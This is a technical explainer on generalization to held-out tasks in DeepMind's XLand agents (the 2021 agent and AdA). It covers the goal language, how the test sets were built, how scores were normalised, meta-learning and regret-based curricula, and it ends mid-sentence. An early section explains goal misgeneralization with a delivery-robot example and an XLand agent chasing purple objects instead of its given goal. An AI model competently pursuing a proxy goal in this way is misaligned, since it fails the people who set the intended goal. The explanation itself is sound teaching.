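# Held-out task generalization in DeepMind's XLand agents

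## What are XLand and the two agents trained in it?

XLand is a simulated three-dimensional world in which software generates both the terrain and the games played on it. DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, built it to train an agent (a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them) on a huge number of games, and then to test the agent on games it had never played. DeepMind did this with two agents.

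The first agent came from DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team. DeepMind announced it on 27 July 2021 in a blog post, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play*, and Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues gave the technical account the same day in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*. DeepMind did not name the agent, so it is called "the 2021 agent" here. It belonged to the last of five generations. Each generation after the first learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous one.

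The second agent is AdA (Adaptive Agent). It learned in XLand 2.0, an extended version of the environment where an agent often has to discover the rules of a game by experiment. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) described AdA in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, presented at ICML. Jakob Bauer, Jakub Sygnowski and Nathalie Bradley-Schmieg worked on both projects.

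Each agent received its goal as an input, written in a small formal language with a fixed vocabulary. A "new goal" in XLand is therefore a new formula in a familiar language. Success on a new goal shows that the agent can act on that formula, but does not show that it could infer an unstated goal from past rewards.

### Reinforcement learning and held-out tests

Both agents learned by reinforcement learning, which is large-scale trial and error. At each step, the agent acts, and the environment changes in response and returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations so far into its next action. In both agents, the policy is a neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the agent more often takes actions that tend to bring more reward. The training procedure needs the reward, but the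 policy doesn't have to receive it as an input, and the 2021 agent's policy did not.

The method's earlier successes were narrow. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, beat world-champion programs in all three, but it learned each game in a separate training run and, as DeepMind pointed out, had to repeat the process to learn another. With XLand, DeepMind hoped that an agent trained on enough different games would cope with one it had not seen.

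Researchers test generalization on held-out tasks, which they keep out of training and use only for evaluation, because a good score on the training tasks might reflect only familiarity. Zero-shot performance is how well the agent does on its first attempt at a held-out task, and few-shot performance is how well it does after a few attempts. The agent's weights stay fixed in both cases, so any improvement between attempts has to come from its memory.

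### Learning the wrong goal

A good training score also doesn't show which goal the agent is pursuing. It could be the intended goal, which is the one the designers want it to pursue, or a proxy goal, which is something else that was correlated with reward in training. As long as the two coincide, an agent pursuing either one gets the same reward, so nobody can tell from its score which goal it has.

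Suppose a company trains delivery robots by rewarding them for each parcel they leave at the house whose number matches the label. On the training streets, by chance, the right house always has a red door. The company then sends two robots to a street where the neighbour's house has the red door instead. One robot walks past the correct house, climbs the neighbour's steps without trouble and leaves the parcel at the red door. The other heads for the correct house but falls on steps steeper than any it has climbed before.

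Both robots fail to deliver their parcels correctly, but for different reasons. The first robot shows goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues a proxy goal in a new situation, here a new street. The second robot shows a capability failure, meaning that it could not do what the goal required. Both failures score zero, so telling them apart requires looking at the robots' behaviour.

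In XLand, the intended goal is whatever formula the agent receives. An agent would be pursuing a proxy if it ran to the nearest purple object regardless of the formula, because purple objects had often earned reward in training. If it headed for the right object but could not get up the ramp, that would be a capability failure.

### Worlds and players

An XLand task combines a world, a game and the policies of any other players. The world is the starting state of the physical scene. Stooke and colleagues generated each world from a grid of tiles at up to six heights, with ramps between levels and a wall around the edge. They estimated that a nine-by-nine grid allows more than 10<sup>16</sup> distinct layouts, not counting the placement of objects.

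Objects come in three colours (black, purple and yellow) and four shapes (cube, sphere, pyramid and slab). They roll, fall and collide under simulated physics, and players can pick them up and carry them with a beam. There are up to three players, coloured blue, red and green, and each has one of two gadgets. The freeze gadget fixes an object in place for five seconds. The tagging gadget removes an object or another player from the world for three seconds, and the target then reappears where it started the game.

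A game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes in real time, with 7.5 decisions per second. The game continues after a player reaches its goal. A player receives one unit of reward for each step at which its goal is true, up to a maximum of 900, so it gets more reward by reaching the goal quickly and keeping it true.

The same goal can require quite different behaviour in different worlds. A player whose goal is to be near a purple sphere should stand still if the sphere is at its feet. If the sphere is out of sight, the player has to search, and in a maze it has to remember where it has been. If the sphere is rolling downhill, the player has to intercept it, and a freeze gadget helps.

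Co-players also change the problem, because a co-player's policy is part of the agent's environment, and the co-player may be competing with the agent. Stooke and colleagues imagined two players who each have the goal of holding either a purple or a yellow sphere. If the co-player grabs the purple sphere and runs, the agent's best response is to fetch the yellow one. If the co-player tags on sight, the best response may be to hide or to tag first.

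### How a goal is written and rewarded

Goals are built up from predicates, true-or-false statements about the state of the world. In the first version of XLand each predicate uses one of four relations:

- near(a, b) is true when the two things are at most one metre apart. A player is 1.65 metres tall.
- see(a, b) is true, when a is a player, if b would appear in that player's field of view. When a is an object, it is true if nothing blocks the straight line between the centres of the two.
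- on(a, b) is true when a player or object touches the upper surface of a floor of a given colour.
- hold(a, b) is true when player a has object b in its beam. Two players can hold the same object at once.

Filling in the players, objects and floor colours gives 212 predicates, each of which can also be negated. Slabs never appear in goals, so they serve only as obstacles or tools.

A goal joins predicates in two layers. Predicates linked by "and" form an option, and a goal consists of one or more options linked by "or". The player gets its reward if every predicate in at least one option is true. Write φ<sub>ij</sub>(s) for the truth value, 1 or 0, of predicate j in option i when the world is in state s. With k options, and n<sub>i</sub> predicates in option i, the reward is

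$$r_g(s)=\max_{i=1}^{k}\Big[\min_{j=1}^{n_i}\varphi_{ij}(s)\Big]=\min\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\prod_{j=1}^{n_i}\varphi_{ij}(s),\;1\Big)$$

The two forms are equivalent. Within an option, the minimum (or the product) is 1 only if every predicate is true. Across options, the maximum is 1 if at least one option holds. The second form is capped at 1, so satisfying two options gives no more reward than satisfying one.

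An example from Stooke and colleagues has two options. Either the player holds a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or it is near a yellow sphere and sees an opponent who is not holding the yellow sphere:

[hold(me, purple sphere) and near(me, yellow sphere)] or [near(me, yellow sphere) and see(me, opponent) and not(hold(opponent, yellow sphere))]

Here is how the formula plays out in three successive states of an imagined game.

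| State of the world | Option 1 | Option 2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player holds the purple sphere. The yellow sphere is across the room and the opponent is out of sight. | 1 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 0 × 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Still carrying the purple sphere, the player comes within a metre of the yellow one. | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 0 × 1 = 0 | 1 |
| The player has dropped the purple sphere. The opponent walks into view and takes hold of the yellow one, still within a metre of the player. | 0 × 1 = 0 | 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 | 0 |

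In the last state, the player needs only one more predicate to become true to get its reward. If the opponent lets go of the yellow sphere, option 2 becomes true. The player could also pick the purple sphere up again and return to option 1. The better choice depends on the opponent and on how far the purple sphere has rolled.

Training maximises the expected discounted sum of these rewards over a whole game. The reward at step t is multiplied by γ<sup>t</sup>, with γ set to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away (about 13 seconds) counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

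Stooke and colleagues calculated that the language's roughly 200 predicates, combined into goals of three options with three predicates each, allow more than 10<sup>18</sup> different goals and more than 10<sup>37</sup> two-player games. An agent could see only a tiny fraction of these in training, so it is easy to find unfamiliar combinations for a test. But there are only 212 individual predicates, few enough that an agent could practise them all.

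A game gives each player its own goal, and the relation between the goals decides whether the players compete or cooperate. Hide and seek takes one predicate per player:

- Seeker: see(me, opponent)
- Hider: not(see(opponent, me))

"Me" and "opponent" swap meaning between the two lines, so both goals depend on whether the seeker has the hider in view. The seeker earns reward on the steps when it does, and the hider earns reward on the rest of the 900 steps. If both players instead had the same goal, such as bringing a yellow pyramid near a yellow sphere, the game would be fully cooperative.

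### What the 2021 agent observes

At each step the 2021 agent receives a first-person colour image of 96 by 72 pixels, its own acceleration, its last action and signals from its "hand" that indicate whether it is holding something, how far away the held object is and what force it is applying. It also receives its goal as a pair of small matrices that encode the predicates and how they combine, although DeepMind described the goal to general readers as text.

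The agent does not see the other players' goals, so a seeker can only tell that the other player is a hider by watching what it does.

The policy also doesn't see the reward. The part of the network that estimates future reward during training receives the previous step's reward, but it doesn't choose actions. So when the 2021 agent is tested on a new goal, it gets no signal that it has succeeded. It has to recognise from the image and its other observations that the formula has become true, and then stay put (or keep holding).

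### What XLand 2.0 added

An agent that has a complete description of its goal and already knows the physics can in principle do well on its first attempt. The AdA team wanted tasks where that would not be enough, so XLand 2.0 adds production rules, which change how the world behaves from one game to the next (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*).

A production rule has a condition, which is a predicate, and a list of objects to create, which may be empty. When the condition becomes true, the objects in it vanish and the listed ones appear. Take this rule:

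near(yellow sphere, black cube) → purple cube, black cube

Suppose the player's goal is hold(me, purple cube) and the world contains no purple cube at the start. The player has to make one by carrying the yellow sphere to within a metre of the black cube. Both objects then disappear, and a purple cube and a new black cube replace them. The player can then pick up the purple cube and earn reward for as long as it holds it.

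This task is short if the player can read the rule. Bauer and colleagues could also hide some or all of the rule in three ways, each of which leaves AdA with a different part of it.

| What the designers hide | What AdA receives |
|---|---|
| Nothing | near(yellow sphere, black cube) → purple cube, black cube |
| The whole rule | Notice that a rule exists |
| An object, here the black cube | near(yellow sphere, hidden object 1) → purple cube, hidden object 1 |
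| The condition's predicate | hidden predicate 1(yellow sphere, black cube) → purple cube, black cube |

A hidden object does not appear in any of the game's rules, and the numbering lets the agent tell hidden objects apart. AdA can always see the goal but may not know how to achieve it.

Experimenting to find the hidden rules can use up objects the player needs. The task generator also adds dead ends, which are rules that consume objects and produce only useless ones. In the test task Wrong Pair Disappears, the player must hold a black cube that doesn't exist at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube and another destroys the objects needed to make it, so a wrong guess can ruin the attempt.

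For this reason, XLand 2.0 allows repeated attempts. Each attempt, called a trial, lasts 10 to 40 seconds (75 to 300 steps). The world then returns to its starting state, except that the player faces a random direction. An episode is a series of trials of the same task, between one and six in training. AdA's memory carries over from trial to trial and resets only when the episode ends. In the purple-cube game, AdA might spend most of its first trial pushing objects together and get hold of the cube with 20 steps left, for a reward of 20. If it remembers which pair worked, it can go straight to them in the next trial and perhaps earn 150.

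Bauer and colleagues built four tasks to show why an agent needs to experiment. All four have the same world, the same objects and the same number of rules, all fully hidden, so AdA's observations on the first step are identical in each. But the rules themselves differ, as does the behaviour that solves each task, so the agent has to try things out to learn which task it is in.

In exchange, the goals became simpler. Each XLand 2.0 goal is a single predicate or its negation, never a combination of several. Bauer and colleagues dropped the relation on(a, b) and every other reference to floors, and added touching(a, b), which requires a and b to be within a millimetre of each other. Most of the complexity now lies in the chain of events leading to the goal rather than in the goal's formula.

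AdA also observes more than its predecessor did.

| Input | 2021 agent | AdA |
|---|---|---|
| First-person image | Yes | Yes |
| Own goal | Yes, possibly with several options | Yes, one predicate or its negation |
| Signals from the hand | Yes | Yes |
| Previous action | Yes | Yes |
| Previous reward | No | Yes |
| Production rules | None exist | The visible parts |
| Time and trial information | No | Yes |

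The previous reward is the addition that matters most for questions about goals. When the 2021 agent satisfies a formula it has not seen before and then stays in the rewarding state, the formula is its only information about what counts as success. AdA can also notice what earned a reward and do it again, whether or not it made full use of the formula. Its gains over several trials are therefore good evidence that it learns quickly from experience, but weaker evidence about how closely it follows the goal it was given.

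## What was held out, and how was success measured?

A good score on a held-out task is stronger evidence of generalization the more the task differs from the training tasks. Its meaning also depends on how the researchers defined a good score. The two XLand teams made different choices about how far the held-out tasks were from training and what counted as success.

### The 2021 test set

Stooke and colleagues tested the 2021 agent on 1,678 pairs of a world and a game. The agent played each pair with seven co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks, so there are far fewer distinct games than tasks. One co-player stands idle and another acts at random. The other five are agents DeepMind had trained earlier in the project on simpler tasks, such as games in which every goal is a single predicate.

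The researchers sorted games by competitiveness and balance, because random drawing almost never produces a fully competitive game and would have made a lopsided test. To find a game's competitiveness, they listed every combination of truth values its predicates can take and kept those in which at least one player earns reward. Competitiveness is the share of these in which some other player earns nothing, and cooperativeness is the remaining share. Balance is meant to capture whether the players' goals are equally hard. It is the highest cooperativeness the game could reach if the colours in the players' goals were swapped around, since an object's colour should hardly affect how hard it is to find or carry.

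Suppose one player wants the yellow pyramid near the black cube and the other wants the purple pyramid near the black cube. Of the four combinations of truth values, one gives reward to both players, two give reward to only one player, and one gives reward to neither, so competitiveness is 2/3. Changing "purple" to "yellow" in the second goal makes the two goals identical, so the balance is 1.

The researchers divided the range of competitiveness and balance into bins and took the same number of games from each. Within each bin, they took equal numbers of games for each number of options and predicates. No goal had more than three options, no option had more than three predicates, and no game used more than six different predicates. As a result, short goals make up a much larger share of the test set than of the goal language, where long formulas vastly outnumber them. An average over the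 test set therefore describes the mixture the researchers designed rather than a typical XLand game.

The evaluation worlds came mostly from a separate training run, in which an agent learned to find one yellow object. A new world entered that agent's training pool only if the agent reached the object in at least one of 100 attempts but in fewer than half of them. As the agent improved, the worlds that met this condition became harder, with long routes, forks and narrow paths that were easy to fall off. The researchers took worlds from every stage of the run, so the set ranges from open rooms to difficult terrain. They added some layouts that the process rarely produced, such as a single central island or two areas joined by a door-like gap. Each world contains twelve objects, one for each pairing of colour and shape.

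The researchers then generated a validation set of 2,900 world-game pairs in the same way. At first, its only co-players were the idle and random policies, and the best agent from each generation joined them once that generation finished. Researchers use a validation set to make decisions during training so they can keep the test set for the final measurement.

It is hard to say what skill an automatically generated task requires, so the team also wrote 42 tasks by hand and kept them out of training and the other two sets. Some are familiar games, including Hide and Seek, Capture the Flag and King of the Hill, in which a player earns reward while it is the only one on top of the hill. In Catch Em All, two players must gather five particular objects from across the world. Others, such as Stop Rolling and Tool Use, pose physical problems. The generator would produce many of these tasks very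 rarely or never, so they test generalization beyond the training distribution better than the 1,678 generated pairs do, although there are few of them.

### What counted as a new game

In their main text, Stooke and colleagues describe the validation set as excluding games and worlds "within a certain distance" of the test set. Their appendix gives a more specific but less demanding rule, under which the generator discards any proposed training game that is identical to a test or validation game or can be made identical by recolouring its objects. It also discards any world that matches a test or validation world. The appendix sets no minimum distance beyond this, so a training game could differ from a test game by one predicate.

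The recolouring condition removes an obvious kind of near-duplicate. If a test game involves a yellow sphere and a black cube, the agent can't have practised the same game with a purple sphere and a yellow cube.

But the rule applies to whole games, which include every player's goal, so a held-out game can still give the agent a goal it has seen in training. Suppose the agent's goal in a test game is near(me, yellow sphere) and its opponent's is hold(me, black cube). The generator will not use this pair in training, but it can still pair near(me, yellow sphere) with a different opponent goal. If it does, the agent will receive the same formula in training and in the test, because it never sees its opponent's goal.

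This probably happened often with short goals. The 212 predicates and their negations make only 424 single-predicate goals, and the 2021 agent trained on about 700,000 games, so it very likely practised nearly all of them. A repeat is much less likely for a goal with three options of three predicates. Stooke and colleagues found that normalised scores tended to be higher for goals with more predicates. This is some evidence that repeated short goals don't explain the agent's success, but it isn't conclusive. The policies that set the reference scores may have done worse on long goals, which would raise the agent's normalised scores.

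Held-out goals were new combinations of the relations, colours and shapes used in training, and the physics was also the same. Training also taught the agent to recognise the predicates in its goal, by having one component of its network predict which of them were currently true. The agent could not have received a goal about a new relation, because its input encodes each predicate by selecting from a fixed set of relations, colours and shapes.

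New combinations can still be hard. An agent that can approach a yellow sphere and keep an opponent away from a purple cube may fail to choose the right one to do first, or to switch to a third option that has just become easier than both. The test set measures whether the agent can combine known parts in unfamiliar ways, so it offers no evidence on how the agent would handle a new concept.

### How far apart are two goals?

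The team defined a distance between goals in order to study how gradually the properties of games change when someone edits them. Write φ(s) for the list of truth values of all the predicates in state s, and N<sub>φ</sub> for the number of different lists that can occur. The distance between goals g<sub>i</sub> and g<sub>j</sub> is

$$\lVert g_i-g_j\rVert=\frac{\#\{\varphi(s): r_{g_i}(s)\neq r_{g_j}(s)\}}{N_{\varphi}}$$

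The distance between two goals is the share of truth-value combinations in which one goal gives reward and the other doesn't. It is 0 for logically equivalent goals and 1 for a goal and its negation.

Take two goals that share a predicate:

- Goal A: hold(me, purple sphere) and near(me, yellow sphere)
- Goal B: hold(me, purple sphere) and see(me, opponent)

Three predicates give eight combinations. In the four where the player isn't holding the purple sphere, neither goal gives reward, so they agree. The other four are as follows.

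| Near the yellow sphere | Sees the opponent | Reward under A | Reward under B | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 | No |
| Yes | No | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| No | Yes | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 | No |

Goals A and B differ in two of the eight combinations, so the distance between them is 0.25. The distance between two games is the average of the distances between each player's goals. If the first player has goal A in one game and goal B in the other, and the second player has the same goal in both, the games are 0.125 apart.

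The measure compares only the logic of two goals, so it can be a poor guide to how differently an agent has to behave. The goals near(me, purple sphere) and near(me, yellow sphere) differ in two of four combinations, a distance of 0.5, although an agent would pursue them in almost the same way. Two goals that each require three predicates, with none in common, each earn reward in one eighth of the combinations and differ in 14 out of 64, a distance of about 0.22. These unrelated goals are therefore closer together than the two that differ only in colour. A minimum distance of this kind would not have guaranteed that the test required new behaviour, and the recolouring rule is in some respects the better safeguard.

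### AdA's test and probe tasks

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* tested AdA on 1,000 tasks from the same generator that produced its training tasks, in worlds AdA had not trained in. The generator first picks a goal at random. It then adds a chain of one to four production rules that the player must trigger to obtain the objects in the goal. The world starts with the ingredients for the first rule and up to ten distractor objects, which have no role in the chain. Finally, the generator adds dead ends and picks at random which parts of the rules to hide.

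The researchers kept these tasks out of training by rejection sampling. They drew candidate tasks and discarded any whose game, meaning the goal together with its production rules, appeared in the training set. They describe no check for recoloured copies of training games.

As in 2021, the condition applies to the whole game, but it has a larger effect here because every XLand 2.0 goal is a single predicate or its negation. By a rough count, the vocabulary allows several hundred such goals. The training pool for the single-player AdA contained 500,000 games, or roughly a thousand per goal, so AdA had almost certainly trained on every goal in the test. The worlds and combinations of rules were new, so a high score shows that AdA can work out unfamiliar rules to reach a familiar goal. The 2021 tests are more relevant evidence for success on unfamiliar goals.

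Bauer and colleagues also wrote 58 probe tasks by hand, 30 for one player and 28 for two, and kept them out of training. Each presents a situation that a person can understand by watching. In Pyramid in a Haystack, the player needs a yellow pyramid and must find and hold a purple cube to make one appear, in a world cluttered with irrelevant objects and rules. In Push, Don't Lift, two hidden rules destroy objects when the player lifts them, so the player has to discover that it can push cubes with its body, whereas almost all training tasks require lifting. In Irreversible Production for Two, the players must trigger three rules in the right order to make a yellow sphere, and two other rules destroy objects they need.

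The team used scores on the probe tasks to help choose the training settings for its best agent, although AdA's weights never changed in response to those tasks. This may have inflated the reported scores, but probably only slightly, since the team did very little tuning of this kind.

### The 2021 reference score

Raw reward can't be compared across tasks. A player whose goal is to stay near a stationary sphere can earn almost 900. In hide and seek, the two players split a total of 900, so an excellent player facing an equally good one may earn only 450. Stooke and colleagues therefore divided the agent's reward by a reference level for each game.

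They would have liked to use the reward of the best possible policy, but nobody knows what that policy is. They used a Nash equilibrium of trained agents as a substitute. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. In this case one side chooses a mixture of agents to pursue the goal, and the other side chooses the opposition that makes this hardest. The reference score is what the best mixture can guarantee. As a formula, for a policy π with goal g,

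$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{\min_{\text{opposition}}\ \mathbb{E}_w[R_\pi]}{\max_{\pi'}\ \min_{\text{opposition}}\ \mathbb{E}_w[R_{\pi'}]}$$

where R is the reward from a game and the expectation is an average over worlds.

Suppose two trained agents can each face two opponents, X and Y. The first agent earns 600 against X and 200 against Y, and the second earns 200 against X and 600 against Y. Either agent alone can guarantee only 200. Choosing between them by coin toss earns an average of 400 against either opponent, so the reference score is 400. If a new agent earns 500 against X and 450 against Y, it can guarantee 450, so its normalised score is 450/400, or 112.5 per cent.

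Under the formal definition, a score can't exceed 100 per cent, because the maximum in the denominator includes the agent under evaluation. But for the test set, the researchers fixed the reference population in advance as the seven test co-players, which did not include the 2021 agent. The agent could therefore score above 100 per cent, and its median normalised score was 112 per cent. On half of the test tasks, it did at least 12 per cent better than the best score that could be guaranteed with the older policies. It is unknown how much better a perfect player would have done.

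### Percentiles, with ten tasks

An average over tasks can hide total failure on some of them, so Stooke and colleagues described each agent by 51 numbers, its normalised scores at every percentile from 0 to 50. For example, the score at the 10th percentile is the level the agent reaches or exceeds on 90 per cent of tasks. Here are invented results for ten tasks, in order of normalised score.

| Task | Reference reward | Agent's reward | Normalised score |
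|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| 3 | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| 4 | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| 5 | 800 | 880 | 110% |
| 6 | 600 | 660 | 110% |
| 7 | 50 | 60 | 120% |
| 8 | 400 | 500 | 125% |
| 9 | 200 | 260 | 130% |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 150% |

The agent earned some reward on nine tasks out of ten, so its participation is 90 per cent. Its 10th percentile score is 30 per cent, because it scored lower than that on one task in ten, and its median score is 110 per cent. The raw average is about 278, and more than half of that comes from tasks 5 and 6.

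A specialist that scores zero on six of the tasks and 400 per cent on the other four has an average normalised score of 160 per cent, well above the first agent's 91.5 per cent. But it scores zero at every percentile from 0 to 50, so Stooke and colleagues would call the first agent better. They rank one agent above another only if it dominates, meaning that it scores at least as high at all 51 percentiles and strictly higher at one or more. Many pairs of agents can't be ranked this way. An agent with zero on four tasks and 200 per cent on the other six would score lower than the first agent at the 10th percentile but higher at the median, so neither dominates.

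Stopping at the 50th percentile favors breadth, which suits a project about general capability. It also means that an agent's scores on its best tasks don't count, except as far as they raise the median.

Task 10 illustrates a weakness of the reference score. The agent got its highest normalised score on this task by earning 30 where the reference was 20, in a game that lasts 900 steps. When the older policies did badly, a small absolute gain can produce a high normalised score. Stooke and colleagues found that normalised scores were higher in more competitive games, and they interpreted this as improvement relative to the older policies. They also reported average raw reward for the hand-authored tasks. Since no policy can earn more than 900, an average of 450 would be at least half of what the best possible policy could earn.

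During training, the researchers used a simplified version of the dominance test. They trained several agents in parallel and regularly compared them on the validation set. From the third generation on, a copy of one agent could replace another if the first did at least as well at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles and its combined score over the three was more than 1 per cent higher. The copy kept the better agent's weights and slightly altered its training settings. These comparisons did not use test scores, but the generator made training, validation and test games in much the same way, so the process pushed agents towards doing well on tasks like those in the test set.

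### The 2023 reference score

For AdA, the researchers handled the same problem differently, by fine-tuning a version of the agent on the test tasks themselves. For each task, they recorded the highest reward this version earned in the last trial of an episode, across episodes of up to 13 trials. AdA's score on a task is its own last-trial reward divided by that maximum.

Suppose the reference score for the purple-cube game is 200. If AdA earns 20 when it has only one trial, its zero-shot score is 10 per cent. If it earns 150 in the last trial of a three-trial episode, its score for three trials is 75 per cent, and the rise from 10 to 75 is the evidence that it adapted. Only the last trial counts, so AdA can experiment in the earlier ones without lowering its score. Bauer and colleagues tested it with 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 trials, although it had trained with at most six. They mainly reported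 the median and the 20th percentile of the results.

AdA can also score above 100 per cent, either because results vary randomly between runs or because the version being tested is better at a task than the fine-tuned one. A more serious problem is that the fine-tuned version may fail in the same ways as AdA. If neither learns a trick that a task requires, the reference score will be low, and a poor performance will look close to the best achievable. The researchers avoided this problem on individual probe tasks by reporting raw rewards, both for AdA and for the human players who tried the single-player tasks.

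The percentages for the two agents are not comparable because they are measured against different baselines. At 80 per cent, the 2021 agent fell somewhat short of what a group of older, mostly weaker policies could guarantee, while AdA came fairly close to a version of itself that had trained on the task.

### What does one rewarded step show?

Participation is the easiest of these measures to satisfy. A 2021 agent participates in a task if its goal is true for one step out of 900, about an eighth of a second. An agent could achieve that by chance, or by passing through the right state without recognising it. The best agent of the second generation earned some reward on 91 per cent of test tasks, but its 10th percentile score was only 23 per cent.

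An agent can also satisfy some goals by doing nothing. Stooke and colleagues removed trivial games from the test set, but they counted a goal as trivial only if it earns reward in every combination of truth values or in none. The goal not(near(purple sphere, yellow cube)) earns reward in half of the combinations, so it isn't trivial. But if the two objects start far apart, a player who stands still earns the full 900 unless another player brings them together. The game generator negates predicates freely, so such goals are probably not rare.

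To limit such free rewards in training, the researchers ran a random policy on each proposed task and used the task only if that policy did badly. They describe no equivalent filter for the test set. They also don't report, alongside the agent's test results, what an idle or random policy would score in the agent's place. Both policies appear only as co-players. Without those baselines, readers cannot tell how much of the agent's participation came from free rewards.

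This problem affects the normalised scores less, because the idle policy is in the population that sets the reference. If standing still guarantees the maximum of 900, the reference is also 900 and no agent can score above 100 per cent. The 2021 agent's median of 112 per cent must therefore come from tasks where idling does not earn the maximum. Its normalised scores also tended to be higher on tasks where more predicates had to change before any option became true, which are the tasks where an idle player is least likely to succeed.

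An agent is less likely to succeed at AdA's test tasks by doing nothing. The objects in the goal usually don't exist when a trial starts, so standing still seldom earns any reward. Negated goals may be an exception, since a statement such as "the player is not holding a purple cube" may already be true when there is no purple cube.

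## How well did the 2023 Adaptive Agent do when it had to discover the rules?

AdA usually earned some reward on its first attempt at a held-out task, and on most tasks it earned more once it had several attempts. Bauer and colleagues always showed AdA the goal but sometimes hid the production rules, in which case it had to discover how to reach the goal.

How much the agent had to discover varied by task. Most of the 30 single-player probe tasks hide all their rules, but three show the player every rule, and five have no production rules and test only navigation and memory. In Don't Peek, the goal is already met at the start and the player destroys any object it looks at, so the best strategy is to look only at the sky.

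### How memory becomes a learning procedure

AdA learns slowly through reinforcement learning, which changes the network's weights over billions of steps. It also learns quickly within a single episode of at most four minutes, mainly by changing the contents of its memory. Training maximises reward over the whole episode of one to six trials, so it favours weights that make good use of that memory.

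Suppose one of two pairs of objects makes the purple cube, and each pair is equally likely to be the right one. An agent that tries the right pair first earns 150 in that trial. If it tries the wrong pair first, it has time to earn only 60. An agent that forgets everything between trials therefore averages 105 per trial, or 315 over three trials. An agent that remembers which pair worked also averages 105 in the first trial, but it earns 150 in each of the next two, for an average total of 405. Training adjusts the weights towards whatever behaviour produces the extra 90.

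The right pair differs from task to task, so the weights can't store the answer. They have to encode a method for finding it, which is to try a pair, record what happened and use that record in the next trial. If every episode had only one trial, an agent that remembers earlier trials would earn the same as one that doesn't, and training would not favour it. This approach is called meta-reinforcement learning, or learning to learn. Bauer and colleagues built on work by Duan and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, who had shown that a policy with memory can act as a learning algorithm if it observes its rewards and keeps its memory between trials.

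The kind of memory matters too. A recurrent network, the older design, compresses all its observations into one set of numbers, which it overwrites at each step. AdA uses a Transformer-XL, a variant of the architecture behind large language models. It keeps separate records of past steps and uses an operation called attention to retrieve those relevant to the current step, such as a record of two objects touching and a cube appearing in the first trial.

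AdA stores the inputs to each of its six Transformer layers for the last 300 steps. The stored inputs to the higher layers already contain information from earlier steps, so in theory the memory reaches back 6 × 300 = 1,800 steps. That is just enough to cover the longest training episode, which has six trials of up to 300 steps each.

### Learning from a smaller teacher

The researchers first trained a smaller agent for 25 billion steps, then used it as a teacher for AdA's first 4 billion steps, a method called distillation. During this period AdA chose its own actions, and training adjusted its action probabilities both to increase reward and to bring them closer to the teacher's probabilities in the same situations. Afterwards AdA learned from reward alone.

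The teacher had 76 million parameters (weights). The single-player AdA had 353 million and trained for 100 billion steps. Training the teacher took about one week on 64 of Google's AI chips, and training AdA took about four more. AdA's performance had still not levelled off by the end. A separate AdA for two-player tasks had 533 million parameters and trained for 70 billion steps.

Distillation was necessary for large networks. The 533-million-parameter network did much worse than the 76-million-parameter one when both were trained from scratch, but clearly better when both began with a teacher. Even a student the same size as its teacher did much better than the teacher, although both had the same total amount of experience. Bauer and colleagues suspect that agents form poor internal representations early in training and that a new student avoids them. A further round of distillation brought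 a smaller gain.

### Choosing tasks by regret

Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent much. The researchers wanted to pick the ones in between, and they did this with an estimate of regret. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent earns on a task and the reward the best possible policy would earn. In the notation of *TRACED* (2025), the regret of policy π on task θ is

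$$\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi)=U_\theta(\pi^*)-U_\theta(\pi)$$

where U is expected reward and π* is the best possible policy. Here are three invented tasks.

| Task | Best possible reward | AdA's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | 200 | 190 | 10 |
| Solvable but not yet solved | 150 | 40 | 110 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Regret is highest on the tasks where AdA has the most room to improve. If the training procedure instead picked the tasks with the lowest reward, it would pick impossible ones, from which AdA could learn nothing.

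Nobody knows the best possible reward on a generated task, so researchers have to estimate regret. An early method, from *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), trains a second agent in the same environments and uses its reward in place of the best possible one. Another method uses the highest reward the agent itself has earned on the task. According to *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), that works only if the agent has made enough attempts for one of them to come close to the best possible reward.

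The AdA team used a simpler measure, the size of the agent's prediction errors. At every step, AdA's network predicts how much discounted reward is still to come. Call this prediction v̂<sub>t</sub>. The error at step t is

$$f_t=\left|\,r_t+\gamma\,\hat v_{t+1}-\hat v_t\,\right|$$

where r<sub>t</sub> is the reward at that step and γ is the discount factor of 0.99. Suppose AdA predicts 10 units of future reward just before two objects touch. They turn into a purple cube, and the prediction jumps to 40. AdA earns nothing on this step, so the error is |0 + 0.99 × 40 − 10| = 29.6. Large errors suggest that AdA has something left to learn about the task.

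Prediction error is only a rough substitute for regret. If AdA fails at a task every time and correctly predicts that it will earn nothing, the errors are close to zero, even if a perfect player would earn 150. The curriculum would then skip a task that AdA needs to practise. Bauer and colleagues noted a related flaw, that the errors tend to grow as the agent earns more reward. They tried two other measures, but neither did better overall.

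Some later methods replace regret with learnability, defined as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a task. Learnability is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. It is zero when the agent always fails, so these methods also skip those tasks.

The method that uses these estimates is called prioritised level replay ("level" here means a task). It keeps an archive of the 1,000 tasks with the highest estimated regret. Four times out of five, the procedure draws a new task from the pool and has AdA play it, without training on the result. If the new task's estimated regret is higher than the lowest in the archive, the new task goes in and the lowest one drops out. The rest of the time, AdA trains on a task from the archive. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) gives the probability of choosing each archived task as

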